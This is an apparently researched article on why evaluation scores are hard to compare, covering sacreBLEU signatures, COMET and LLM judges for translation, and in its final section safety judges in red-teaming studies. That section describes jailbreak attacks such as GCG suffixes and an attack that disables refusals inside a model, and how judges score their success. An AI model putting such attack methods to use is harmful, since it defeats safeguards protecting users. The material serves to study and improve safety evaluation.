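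Users can also change a score after the program has finished. Cavalin and colleagues used sacreBLEU to score 492 system outputs from WMT 2023. The average was about 29 when the program pooled its counts over each test set, and about 39 when the researchers scored each sentence separately and took the mean. They computed that mean outside the program, and the signature has no field for this step.

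The signature also doesn't record training data. Researchers usually compare scores to find out whether a new method works, which requires systems that differ only in the method. Marie and colleagues trained the same kind of English-German system several times, varying only the maximum length of the sentence pairs they kept. The system scored 30.9 with a limit of 120 tokens and 26.6 with a limit of 60. These scores are comparable, and the second system does translate worse by BLEU, but the reason is a filtering step that papers rarely mention. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* handles the issue well. It reports sacreBLEU scores for a conventional translation system beside those of general language models, and warns that the training differs too much for a direct comparison.

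### Significance and quality

A signature does not show whether a difference in scores could be due to chance. A common check, the paired bootstrap, draws many new test sets from the original by picking sentences at random, with repeats allowed, and scores both systems on each set. If the lead is small or often switches from one system to the other, it may depend on which sentences happened to be in the test. Version 2.0.0 of sacreBLEU added this test and another, approximate randomization. In the documentation's example, two systems score 26.6 and 26.7, and the difference is not significant under either test.

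Large score differences can also fail the significance test. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in the Japanese-English output with a token repeated ten thousand times. The score fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because the extra tokens matched nothing and lowered the precision, but the difference was still not significant under the bootstrap test. When the resampled test sets are as large as the original, about 37% of them leave out any given sentence, and on those sets the two versions are identical.

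Even a statistically significant lead in BLEU may not mean a better translation. NiuTrans's 1.1-point lead in Japanese-English was significant, but chrF, which matches human judgements more closely, put the other system slightly ahead, and the human evaluators at WMT 2020 ranked that system first. *An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) found similar disagreement when it scored the WMT 2022 systems with three metrics, including BLEU and chrF. In only five translation directions, the same system was significantly better than all its rivals on all three metrics.

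### Wrong defaults and faulty code

Standard settings make scores comparable even when the settings do not suit the text. The default tokenizer separates words at spaces and punctuation, but Japanese has no spaces between words. In an example from the documentation, a Japanese translation scores 2.1 with the default tokenizer and 14.5 with a Japanese one. SacreBLEU selects the right tokenizer if the user names the language pair, but it does not detect the language from the text.

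The opposite error occurs with sign-language glosses. In the earlier example from *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*, the default rules raised the score from 10.18 to 25.61. The signature would show the tokenizer as "tok:13a" or "tok:none", so readers could see that the two scores are not comparable. They would still need to know about glosses to recognise that the higher score is misleading.

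The lower score also depends on a default, exponential smoothing. With tokenization off, four of the seven glosses and one of the six pairs match the reference, but none of the five runs of three or the four runs of four do. Without smoothing, those two zeros would make the score zero. Exponential smoothing counts the first length with no matches as half a match and the next as a quarter of one, so the last two precisions become 10% and 6.25%. The geometric mean of the four precisions is then 15.6, and the brevity penalty reduces it to 10.18. Two of the four precisions therefore come from smoothing alone, which is one reason to treat BLEU scores for single sentences with caution.

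A scoring program that does its own tokenization cannot restore text that was altered before researchers received it. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* reviews 14 papers on gloss translation, all of which use the same collection of German television weather forecasts. The German text in that collection is already tokenized and lowercased, with no punctuation, so scores on it are not equivalent to ordinary detokenized BLEU.

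The standard program can also have bugs. According to Safety's copy of the changelog, version 2.2.1 fixed one that made the program use every reference twice. By the definition of BLEU, this should not have changed the scores, because a duplicate reference changes neither the highest count of any n-gram nor the closest reference length. A different bug might have changed them, and because so many researchers use the program, it would have affected many papers in the same way, leaving their scores wrong but still comparable with each other.

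Two of the smoothing methods add a number that the user can choose, and signatures did not include that number until version 1.5.0. Until then, two users could have obtained different scores with identical signatures, although the normal exponential method was unaffected. Version 1.5.0 also changed the default number for one of the two methods from 0 to 0.1. Readers can at least use the version number to identify scores from before a correction.

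### The survey of 769 papers

Marie and colleagues also examined how researchers evaluated translation. They searched the archive of the main computational linguistics conferences for papers from 2010 to 2020 with "MT" or "translation" in the title, and kept the 769 that compared the quality of at least two systems. For each paper, they recorded which metrics it used, whether it included a human evaluation or a significance test, whether it copied scores from earlier papers, and whether it used sacreBLEU. Where scores were copied, they also checked whether all the systems had used exactly the same data, prepared in the same way.

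Of the 769 papers, 98.8% reported BLEU. The figures for the 218 papers from 2019 and 2020 were as follows:

| practice | share of 2019–2020 papers |
|---|---|
| BLEU as the only evidence of quality | 82.1% |
| comparison with scores copied from other papers | nearly 40% |
| comparison of systems that used different data | 38.5% |
| all of these, without sacreBLEU or a significance test | 17.4% |

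The last row represents 38 papers. The team checked the data only in papers with copied scores, and the second and third rows are almost equal, so nearly every paper that copied a score also compared systems built or tested on different data. A standard scoring program would not have made these comparisons sound, because it does not affect how the rival system was trained.

Copying a competitor's scores was rare before 2015. It saves the work of rebuilding their system, but it usually rules out a significance test, which requires the competitor's translations and not just their score. Significance testing declined over the same period, from a peak of 65% of papers in 2011, and fell sharply after 2016.

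SacreBLEU was becoming more popular each year, but the survey describes it as still far from widely adopted in 2020. The survey also defined use generously, counting any paper that had scored at least one system with sacreBLEU. Some of those papers compared sacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools, and many left out the signature.

These results may understate adoption across the field. SacreBLEU was only about two years old in 2020, and the sample excluded papers from WMT, where Post's argument first appeared. The trends in copying and significance testing are harder to dismiss because they cover the whole decade.

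Marie and colleagues call sacreBLEU a "well-acclaimed initiative" but think it can only be a patch for questionable evaluation practices. They propose a guideline that awards a paper one point for meeting each of four conditions:

1. It includes a human evaluation or a metric that agrees with human judgements better than BLEU does.
2. It tests whether the differences between scores are statistically significant.
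3. It computes all the scores itself, or compares copied scores only if a tool such as sacreBLEU guarantees that they are comparable.
4. It compares systems trained, tuned and tested on identical data, unless the data is part of the method under study.

When the team applied this scheme to the 769 papers, the average fell over the years. SacreBLEU's original features help only with the third condition, which supports calling it a patch. But Post set out to solve only that problem, and the other conditions are easier to check once the scores are comparable.

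Later versions of sacreBLEU also help with the second condition. They can run significance tests and download the translations that some competitors submitted to WMT, so a researcher can test a new system against an older one without rebuilding the older one. This does not help with systems whose developers never released their output.

### Adoption after 2020

Four years after Post's paper, many researchers working on non-autoregressive translation still published tokenized BLEU. Non-autoregressive systems produce all the words of a sentence at once instead of one after another, which is faster but usually less accurate. When Schmidt, Pires and colleagues (2022) rescored their own models and several earlier ones in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, the results differed by up to 1.7 points depending on how they treated the reference.

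Part of the difference came from the masking error that Post had warned about. Researchers in this area commonly train models on sentences produced by another translation system. In the English-German data, that system never generated German quotation marks, so the vocabulary built from its output did not contain them. At least one team processed its references with this vocabulary, which replaced the quotation marks with the placeholder for unknown words and artificially raised the scores. SacreBLEU stores the references itself, so teams using it would not have needed to process them.

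Research on sign-language glosses was no more consistent. Of the 14 papers in the 2022 review, three used sacreBLEU, and only four adequately explained how they computed BLEU. Eight also reported BLEU variants with a shorter maximum n-gram length. According to the review, researchers tended to copy earlier scores without knowing whether the evaluation procedures matched.

Two works from 2026 treat SacreBLEU as standard, though two examples cannot show how common this is. The thesis *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* describes it as the canonical implementation. The 2026 paper on related languages follows the complete procedure. It publishes a signature for each metric in an appendix, citing Post's recommendation as the reason, and includes a bootstrap test with 10,000 samples.

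### Why researchers changed their methods

Competitions have the most direct influence, because the organisers compute the scores and the participants cannot choose the program. *Findings of the Covid-19 MLIA Machine Translation Task* (2022) reports that the organisers of a competition on translating Covid-19 information computed their main metric with sacreBLEU so that scores would be consistent. WMT also supplied the tokenization rules that Post adopted. But a competition's rules do not apply to papers published elsewhere. WMT was already using a script with internal tokenization during the years when many papers reported tokenized BLEU from multi-bleu.perl.

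Warnings had little effect by themselves. The script multi-bleu.perl has carried a notice against publishing its scores since October 2017, but Marie and colleagues found that researchers still often published them.

SacreBLEU's convenience probably helped its adoption more than Post's argument did, though no experiment separates the two effects. Users could install it with one command and run it with another, it accepted plain text, and they didn't have to find the test sets themselves. This made the recommended method easier than the old one, which neither the official script nor the warning had done. Even so, the survey shows that adoption was not rapid.

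One obstacle to adoption was that researchers who switched to sacreBLEU could no longer compare their scores with older tokenized ones, and rebuilding every earlier system takes time. Schmidt and colleagues reduced this work in their area by training or rescoring the main kinds of model and publishing the code and sacreBLEU results for four translation directions. Later researchers could then compare new systems with these results instead of the old ones.

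Peer reviewers could require signatures, but the evidence shows them mainly enforcing the use of BLEU itself. Marie and colleagues quote a reviewer for a 2017 conference who was "rather suspicious" of a paper because it reported another metric and no BLEU scores. They argue that their guideline will be useful only if reviewers check whether papers follow it. Their survey won an Outstanding Paper Award at a leading conference in the field (University of Tokyo, 2021), but the award does not oblige reviewers to apply the guideline.

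## When the metric is itself a trained model

As sacreBLEU spread, many translation researchers were also moving to metrics that agree with human readers better than BLEU does. The most popular is COMET, a family of neural networks trained to predict how a person would rate a translation. Researchers call this kind of metric a learned metric. COMET scores from different papers can also be incomparable, for reasons that mostly don't apply to BLEU.

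### How COMET works

BLEU does not distinguish a harmless change of wording from a serious mistake. If the reference is "The committee will publish its report on Friday," an output that replaces "publish" with "release" scores 59.7, and so does one that replaces it with "withhold", because either word breaks the same n-grams. *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) mentions this weakness when explaining why neural metrics gained ground. These metrics depend less on shared wording, and some also compare the output with the source sentence.

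COMET starts from a language model pretrained on text in many languages. The model converts the source, the output and the reference into three lists of numbers. COMET combines these into a single list, and a final layer turns that into a score. In symbols, a system's score on a test set of N segments (sentences or paragraphs) is

$$\text{COMET}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f_\theta(s_i,h_i,r_i)$$

where s_i is the source segment, h_i the system's output and r_i the reference. The function f is the network, and θ stands for the weights that it learned in training. Its developers trained it on translations that people had already rated, adjusting the weights until the predictions came close to the ratings.

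COMET-22, the widely used version, was trained mainly on ratings collected at WMT between 2017 and 2019. Most were direct assessments, in which an annotator scores a translation from 0 to 100. COMET-22's own scores are on a scale from 0 to 1. A related model, COMETKiwi, works without a reference.

COMET takes ordinary text and tokenizes it itself, which removes the most common cause of incomparable BLEU scores. But the weights θ and the software that runs them are now part of the metric.

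### One model, several scores

In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored the WMT 2023 output of one system, "Online-A", with the same COMET-22 model under two versions of the COMET software package.

| direction | package 1.1.2 | package 2.2.2 | change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.796 | 0.837 | +0.041 |
| English to Chinese | 0.911 | 0.862 | −0.049 |
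| German to English | 0.851 | 0.855 | +0.004 |
| Chinese to English | 0.795 | 0.803 | +0.008 |

Users could get the old package without knowing it. Python 3.7, which is discontinued, supports the package only up to version 1.1.2, so the ordinary installation command fetched that version for anyone still using it.

These changes are large for COMET. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) calculated that a COMET-22 lead of 0.017 gives 80% confidence that human ratings would also differ significantly. The change of package moved the English-German score by more than twice that.

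Numerical precision can also affect a metric's scores. Storing a network's weights in fewer bits saves memory and time. Going from 32 bits to 16 made no meaningful difference to COMET-22, but 8-bit arithmetic raised the scores and made them nearly useless. Zouhar and colleagues measured usefulness by pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric puts in the same order as human raters do.

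| direction | score, 32-bit | score, 8-bit | pairwise accuracy, 32-bit | pairwise accuracy, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.822 | 0.852 | 88.5% | 38.5% |
| German to English | 0.841 | 0.860 | 90.1% | 51.6% |
| English to Chinese | 0.842 | 0.881 | 93.3% | 60.8% |
| Chinese to English | 0.799 | 0.872 | 71.7% | 47.5% |

Guessing would get about half the pairs right. The COMET package does not offer 8-bit arithmetic by default, and the team had to modify the software to test it, so this fault probably affects few published scores.

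Some papers report COMET scores without naming the model, though "COMET" can refer to any of more than a dozen networks with different training. Zouhar and colleagues examined 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 and found that 50 (12%) did not say which model they had used, a count they treat as a minimum. Most papers also cite only the first COMET paper, whichever model they used.

### Credit for empty and wrong-language output

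An empty translation shares no words with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero. COMET-22 gave a file of empty lines an average of 0.335 for English to German, against 0.837 for Online-A's real translations. Fluent German sentences unrelated to the source scored 0.373. The network had probably never seen an empty output in training, so it had not learned that one should score zero. For most translation directions, the empty line scored higher than Online-A's translation on about one segment in 400.

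Output in the wrong language can score much higher. Zouhar and colleagues replaced Online-A's Russian translations with its translations of the same English text into other languages, and kept the Russian reference:

| output scored against the Russian reference | COMET-22 |
|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 |
| unrelated Russian sentences | 0.463 |
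| empty lines | 0.316 |

The team recommends setting the scores of empty and wrong-language segments to zero before averaging. This is sensible but adds a hidden setting. If 5% of a system's lines are empty and each would otherwise score about 0.335, the correction lowers the average by about 0.017, which is as large as the lead Lavie and colleagues consider meaningful.

At WMT 2025, some systems translated into standard Arabic when the task was Egyptian Arabic, or wrote Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. The organisers had used automatic metrics to choose systems for human evaluation, and those metrics did not flag the errors. Lavie and colleagues then tested how well each metric could detect catastrophic translations, those that a human annotator had rated below 10 out of 100. For Serbian, a second annotator reached an F1 of 86%, while COMET-22 reached only 42%. For Egyptian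 Arabic, COMET-22 reached 79%, only slightly better than the 76% of a control metric that reads only the source text.

### No common scale across languages

A COMET score of 0.80 for German and one of 0.80 for Chinese do not mean equal quality. COMET is trained on human ratings, and average ratings at WMT range from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali. Some of that spread comes from which systems entered each year. If the network learns to associate a language pair with high ratings, it will give translations in that pair high scores.

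Zouhar and colleagues confirmed this by training new versions of COMET on altered data. When they removed the lowest quarter of the English-German ratings, the average score of an unchanged set of English-German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. Removing the lowest English-Chinese ratings also raised the English-German score, to 0.783.

The same happens with cues other than language. In another experiment, the team put the year of collection in front of every translation in the training data. Ratings had been lowest in 2019 and highest in 2021. The trained network then scored the same set of test translations at 0.737 when they were labeled "2019" and at 0.749 when they were labeled "2021". Real translations don't carry such labels, but a network could pick up similar cues from style or subject matter.

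Many papers average COMET scores over dozens of translation directions. One unusual direction can distort such an average, so Zouhar and colleagues suggest also reporting how many directions a system wins. *FACET*, an entry in the 2026 competition for translation metrics, ranks systems separately within each language pair for the same reason.

Tokenization can also bias trained metrics. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists a paper by Salvin and Hingmire on correcting a bias between Indian scripts that COMET's tokenizer causes. Because the tokenizer is part of the metric, users cannot avoid this bias by preparing their files differently.

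### The sacreCOMET signature

Zouhar and colleagues released a small program called sacreCOMET, named after sacreBLEU. It finds the right paper to cite for a given model, and it prints a signature such as

`Python3.11.8|Comet2.2.2|fp32|unite-mup`

The fields give the Python version, the COMET package version, the numerical precision (here 32-bit) and the model. The program detects the software versions itself, but in the published example the user types in the precision and the model. Unlike sacreBLEU, the program does not compute the score, so its signature is correct only if the user generates it on the machine that did the scoring and describes the run accurately.

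The signature covers three of the nine problems that the team studied:

| problem | in the signature? | what else helps |
|---|---|---|
| package version | yes | installing the current version |
| numerical precision | yes | using 16 or 32 bits |
| unnamed model | yes | linking to the model |
| credit for empty output | no | setting those scores to zero |
| credit for the wrong language | no | automatic language identification |
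| different scales for different language pairs | no | comparing within one pair |
| sensitivity to subject matter or style | no | no known remedy |
| several references | no | no settled method |
| wording of the reference | no | using the same reference |

The last two rows concern the human reference translations. COMET accepts only one reference at a time. Researchers with two references can average the two scores, take the higher one or use a more complicated formula. No method was consistently best in the team's tests. COMET scores also fell sharply when the team replaced WMT's references with freer paraphrases, although the ranking of the systems hardly changed.

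A longer signature could include the reference and any corrections for empty lines, but it could not put German and Chinese scores on one scale, because that problem comes from the metric model's weights. Recording which model was used at least lets readers know which faults to expect.

### Human ratings and metrics at WMT now

WMT bases its official rankings on human ratings and also judges metrics against them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the two rating methods used in 2025. For two language pairs, annotators used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), marking each error with its type and severity. A formula then turned these marks into a score, generally by subtracting one point for each minor error and five for each major error. For the other pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which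 they marked errors as minor or major without recording their types, then chose a score from 0 to 100.

In 2026 WMT changed to contrastive ESA, in which the annotator sees several translations of the same document side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested the method in *Contrastive ESA* with professional translators and ten English-Japanese translations, one of them human. Showing three translations at once cut the time per segment from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and improved agreement between annotators.

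Showing annotators several translations at once also changed the scores. The weakest system, Laniqo, averaged 58.0 when annotators saw one translation at a time, 68.7 when they saw two and 64.5 when they saw three. The strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 80.4, 85.4 and 83.2 in the same layouts. Different annotators may account for some of this, since nobody rated the same document in two layouts. Even so, human scores evidently depend on the procedure as well, and an ESA score from 2025 is not comparable with a contrastive one from 2026.

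The references have changed at the same time. In earlier years, professional translators usually wrote them from scratch. For its 2026 metrics competition, WMT (2026) announced references made by correcting machine output or by generating and selecting translations automatically. COMET is sensitive to the wording of the reference, so this change is another reason not to compare COMET scores across years.

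No single metric has replaced BLEU the way sacreBLEU replaced the older scripts. WMT (2026) listed BLEU, chrF, COMET-22, BERTScore and YiSi-1 as baselines for the competition, along with four general-purpose language models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare texts by a language model's internal representations.

### Language models as judges of translation

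A general language model can rate translations without special training. In 2025 the WMT organisers gave twelve such models the same written instructions, modelled on ESA, and asked them to score each segment. Lavie and colleagues compared the results with human ratings. The first column below shows how well each metric identified the better of two systems, accounting for how certain the human verdict was. The second shows how well it ranked different translations of the same segment. Both measures run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the 14 language pairs that had reference translations.

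| metric | comparing systems | comparing translations of one segment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.527 | 0.274 |

The strongest language models ranked first at comparing systems but did poorly on single segments. Mistral 7B and GPT-4.1 performed very differently with the same instructions. BLEU beat COMET-22, reversing the results of earlier years. The organisers had chosen longer and harder texts and more varied languages, but they say they cannot yet fully explain the reversal.

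The judges also used their scales differently. Two systems' scores had to differ by 6.1 points with GPT-4.1, 3.7 with Claude 4 and only 0.37 with Llama 4 Maverick to give 80% confidence that human ratings would also differ significantly. A two-point lead would therefore be much stronger evidence from Llama 4 Maverick than from GPT-4.1.

This becomes a practical problem when a judge is no longer available. Anyone can download and keep COMET-22, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 run on their developers' servers. If a developer updates a model without changing its name, every metric built on it changes too. Researchers can reduce this risk by using and reporting a dated version. Zouhar and colleagues did so in their COMET study, which reports paraphrasing translations with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, accessed in August 2024. But once the developer withdraws that version, researchers can't use it to score new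 systems.

Researchers then have to choose another judge and rescore the older systems, which they can do only if somebody kept the translations. WMT publishes all submissions to its main translation task together with the sources, references and human ratings, so researchers can rescore its past systems with a new judge. Language-model judges change quickly. None of the four language models on the 2026 list of baselines was among the twelve judges of 2025, while BLEU, chrF and COMET-22 were on both lists.

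Models with downloadable weights avoid the problem because a research group can store the exact judge, and they may now be good enough to serve as judges. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can compare systems better than traditional neural metrics. The organisers of the 2026 metrics competition subtitled their findings "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

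### Lenience towards some systems

Even a fully documented metric may be easier on one system than on another. The clearest cause is that developers use metrics to build their systems. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, for instance, a system generates many candidate translations and keeps the one that a metric rates as most similar to the others:

$$y^*=\arg\max_{h\in C}\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C}u(x,h,h')$$

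Here x is the source, C is the set of candidates, and u is the metric, which uses each candidate h' in turn as the reference. If u is COMET, the system selects translations that COMET scores highly, including those it scores too highly by mistake.

Amrhein and Sennrich looked for errors that metrics miss by generating 100 candidate translations per sentence between German and English and using different metrics to select among them. One German sentence says that a musician left a band in 1970, but the translation selected with COMET had 1980. Selection with chrF++ got 4.6% of numbers wrong, compared with 7.2% for a 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for a 2021 version. Training COMET on additional artificial examples reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Ordinary decoding produced fewer wrong numbers, so this weakness matters most for systems that use COMET to select their output.

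The effect shows up in competition results. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, August 2025) used automatic metrics and warned that it might favour systems that use such selection methods. Shy-hunyuan-MT led that ranking in all but one language pair. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues report that it ranked considerably below the best systems in the human evaluation. For 2026, WMT's organisers planned to stop using automatic scores to choose which systems people would evaluate, except for obvious outliers (WMT, 2026).

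To estimate how much this affects the metrics themselves, Lavie and colleagues repeated their comparison using only translation systems that had very probably not been tuned to a metric, mostly general language models and public translation services. COMET-22's agreement with human raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, level with BLEU's 0.769, which had hardly changed. Much of COMET's poor result that year was therefore due to the systems it scored. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

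It is harder to show that a metric is too lenient when no translation system has been tuned to it. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports that its metric gave machine translations corrected by people an average rank of 1.3, and translations that people wrote from scratch an average rank of 13.3. The corrected versions may have been better. At WMT in 2025, human references reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. But the metric may also favour polished text, and its developers acknowledge that only human ratings can settle the question.

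A signature would not help in either case. The 2025 comparison scored every system with the same COMET-22 model, so readers who checked the version would have found nothing wrong. Readers need the version to know that two scores come from the same metric, but only human ratings of both systems' output can show whether the metric overrated one system relative to the other.

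## The judge: who or what decides that a response is harmful

Researchers check a translation metric against human ratings of translations. They often have no such standard for checking a safety judge, because many studies never define harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition. Another 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judge, and 23 gave none at all. In studies without their own or an adopted definition, whoever picks the judge also decides what counts as harmful, often without saying so.

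### Kinds of judge

Many of the 76 papers combined several kinds of judge, so the counts below overlap.

| judge | papers | what determines the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| trained classifier | 39 | the labelled examples it learned from |
| general model with a judge prompt | 35 | the written instructions and the model's reading of them |
| keyword matching | 14 | a list of refusal phrases |
| human annotator | 13 | a guideline and the annotator's own knowledge |

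Wan and colleagues illustrate how these judges can disagree. A model under attack is asked for fake news and writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, adding that the story is false. Keyword matching counts this as a successful attack because the response contains no refusal. A classifier's judgment depends on whether its categories of harm include misinformation, and a general model's judgment depends on whether its instructions mention misinformation. A human reader may decide that nobody would believe the story.

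Some judges check whether the model did what the request asked, and others check whether the response could cause harm. The joke did what the request asked but could not cause harm.

### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues measured the disagreement by applying eight judges from these papers to the same responses. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using an automated attack called GCG that adds a suffix to each request. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses using a written guideline and considered 48 harmful.

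All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the researcher had labelled harmful. High overall agreement can therefore come mostly from plain refusals, while the judges disagree about the responses that determine the score.

Their mistakes, measured against the human labels, also differed. Keyword matching missed 7 of the 48 harmful responses and flagged 27 harmless ones. HarmBench's own classifier missed 21 and flagged only 6 harmless ones. One person assigned the labels, and another annotator might have judged some responses differently. When Llama-3 answered a fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates, two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and a general model treated it as parody. It is hard to call either verdict a mistake without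 a stated definition of harm.

Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no, so the researcher must also choose a cutoff. With one judge prompt, GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. The ASR depended much less on the cutoff with a prompt that used a scale from 0 to 10, because most scores were near 0 or 10.

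Large differences between attacks remained when the judge changed. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that disables refusals inside the model, and it had a far higher success rate than GCG under every judge, but the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge.

### Rewording the judge prompt

Two studies can use the same judge model but word its instructions differently. Zhang tested how much this matters by writing 12 judge prompts and running each on the same judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge graded responses from six target models, each of which had answered the 400 text requests in HarmBench once at temperature zero. This produced about 28,800 verdicts, of which Zhang discarded 4.6% because the judge's output was not in a readable format.

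All 12 prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that would enable the requested behaviour. They differed in two planned ways. The first was the method of assessment: half told the judge to split the response into separate claims and assess each one, and half asked for a single overall verdict. The second was the judge's role: half cast the judge as an experienced safety expert, and the others only described the task. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations that differed only in wording.

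| target model | lowest rate | highest rate | range over 12 prompts (pp) | largest range from rewording alone (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The last column compares only prompts with the same structure and the same kind of role. The changes in wording were slight. For example, two prompts that asked for an overall verdict without assigning a role opened with "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation" and "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate was 20.3% with the first and 37.5% with the second. Two research groups using these prompts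 could both truthfully report that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had applied a rubric, but their results would differ by 17 points.

Rewording the prompt alone moved a model's rate by up to 10.8 points on average. The planned differences between prompts had smaller effects. Asking for an overall verdict instead of a claim-by-claim assessment raised the average rate from 10.7% to 13.6%, and leaving out the expert role raised it from 11.4% to 12.9%. As with BLEU's tokenization, no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into another, because DeepSeek V3's rate varied by 24 points across the 12 prompts and GPT-4.1's by only two.

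The order of the models was more stable than their rates. Zhang compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average over all pairs of prompts was 0.89. With six models, this means that switching from one prompt to another typically reversed the order of roughly one pair of models out of 15. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate with every prompt, and the reversals involved models with similar rates. GLM-5 looked more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nine of the prompts, less harmful with two, and equally harmful with one.

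Zhang also redrew the set of requests at random many times, and in 83.6% of the draws at least two of the prompts ranked that pair differently. This is less serious than it sounds, because two closely matched models have many chances to swap ranks across 12 prompts.

The effect also depended heavily on the type of request:

| category | requests | average rate | range over 12 prompts (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
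| copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 |
| misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 |
| chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 |
| cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 |
| illegal activities | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 |
| general harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so a range of 39.6 points there shifts the overall rate by about 10 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall rate ranged from 5.7% to 17.6%, or about 12 points. Most of the instability therefore came from copyright, where it is debatable whether, for example, a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The smaller ranges still matter, since the range for chemical and biological requests was nearly as large as the average rate. The judge hardly ever flagged a response in the harassment category, whatever the prompt, so the range of zero there is weak evidence that its judgments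 are stable.

Zhang's experiment shows that different prompts give different results, but not which results are correct, because nobody labelled the responses by hand. It also used only one benchmark, and its main results come from a single judge model, whose own responses were among those it rated. In a second experiment, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of responses on average, MiniMax M2 8.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.9%. But GLM-5 received the third version of every prompt, and those versions had usually produced the highest rates when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, so GLM-5's higher rate could come from the model, the prompts or both.

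### Verdicts that change between runs

Publishing the exact prompt and the name of the judge model would let others repeat the evaluation, but they might still get different verdicts. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, open-source safety testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software called its judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. On borderline responses, the verdict switched between pass and fail in up to about half of 20 identical runs.

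Setting the temperature to zero reduced the problem but did not remove it. Of seven borderline responses, one or two still received different verdicts on different runs, even when Tamba forced the judge to choose the most probable token each time. The test covered only borderline responses, so it does not show how far a whole benchmark's rate would move. Verdicts on clear refusals should rarely change, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

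*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in judging tasks unrelated to safety. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the verdict flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Some newer models do not offer the setting. Tamba notes that Anthropic has withdrawn it for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The GPT-5 models tested in *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic grading for programming coursework, required a temperature of at least 1. When each model graded the work of 23 students five times, GPT-4.1 at temperature zero gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time, while GPT-5 did so for only 13.0%. With models like these, an evaluator has to repeat the judging and report how much the verdicts vary.

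### Judges that outside companies change or withdraw

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has updated the judge behind its Perspective API without changing the name. The API is a free service that gives a text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion.

RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of language models, consists of about 100,000 sentence openings for a model to continue. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective by September 2020. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the same openings with Perspective in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5, the usual threshold for calling a text toxic, had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

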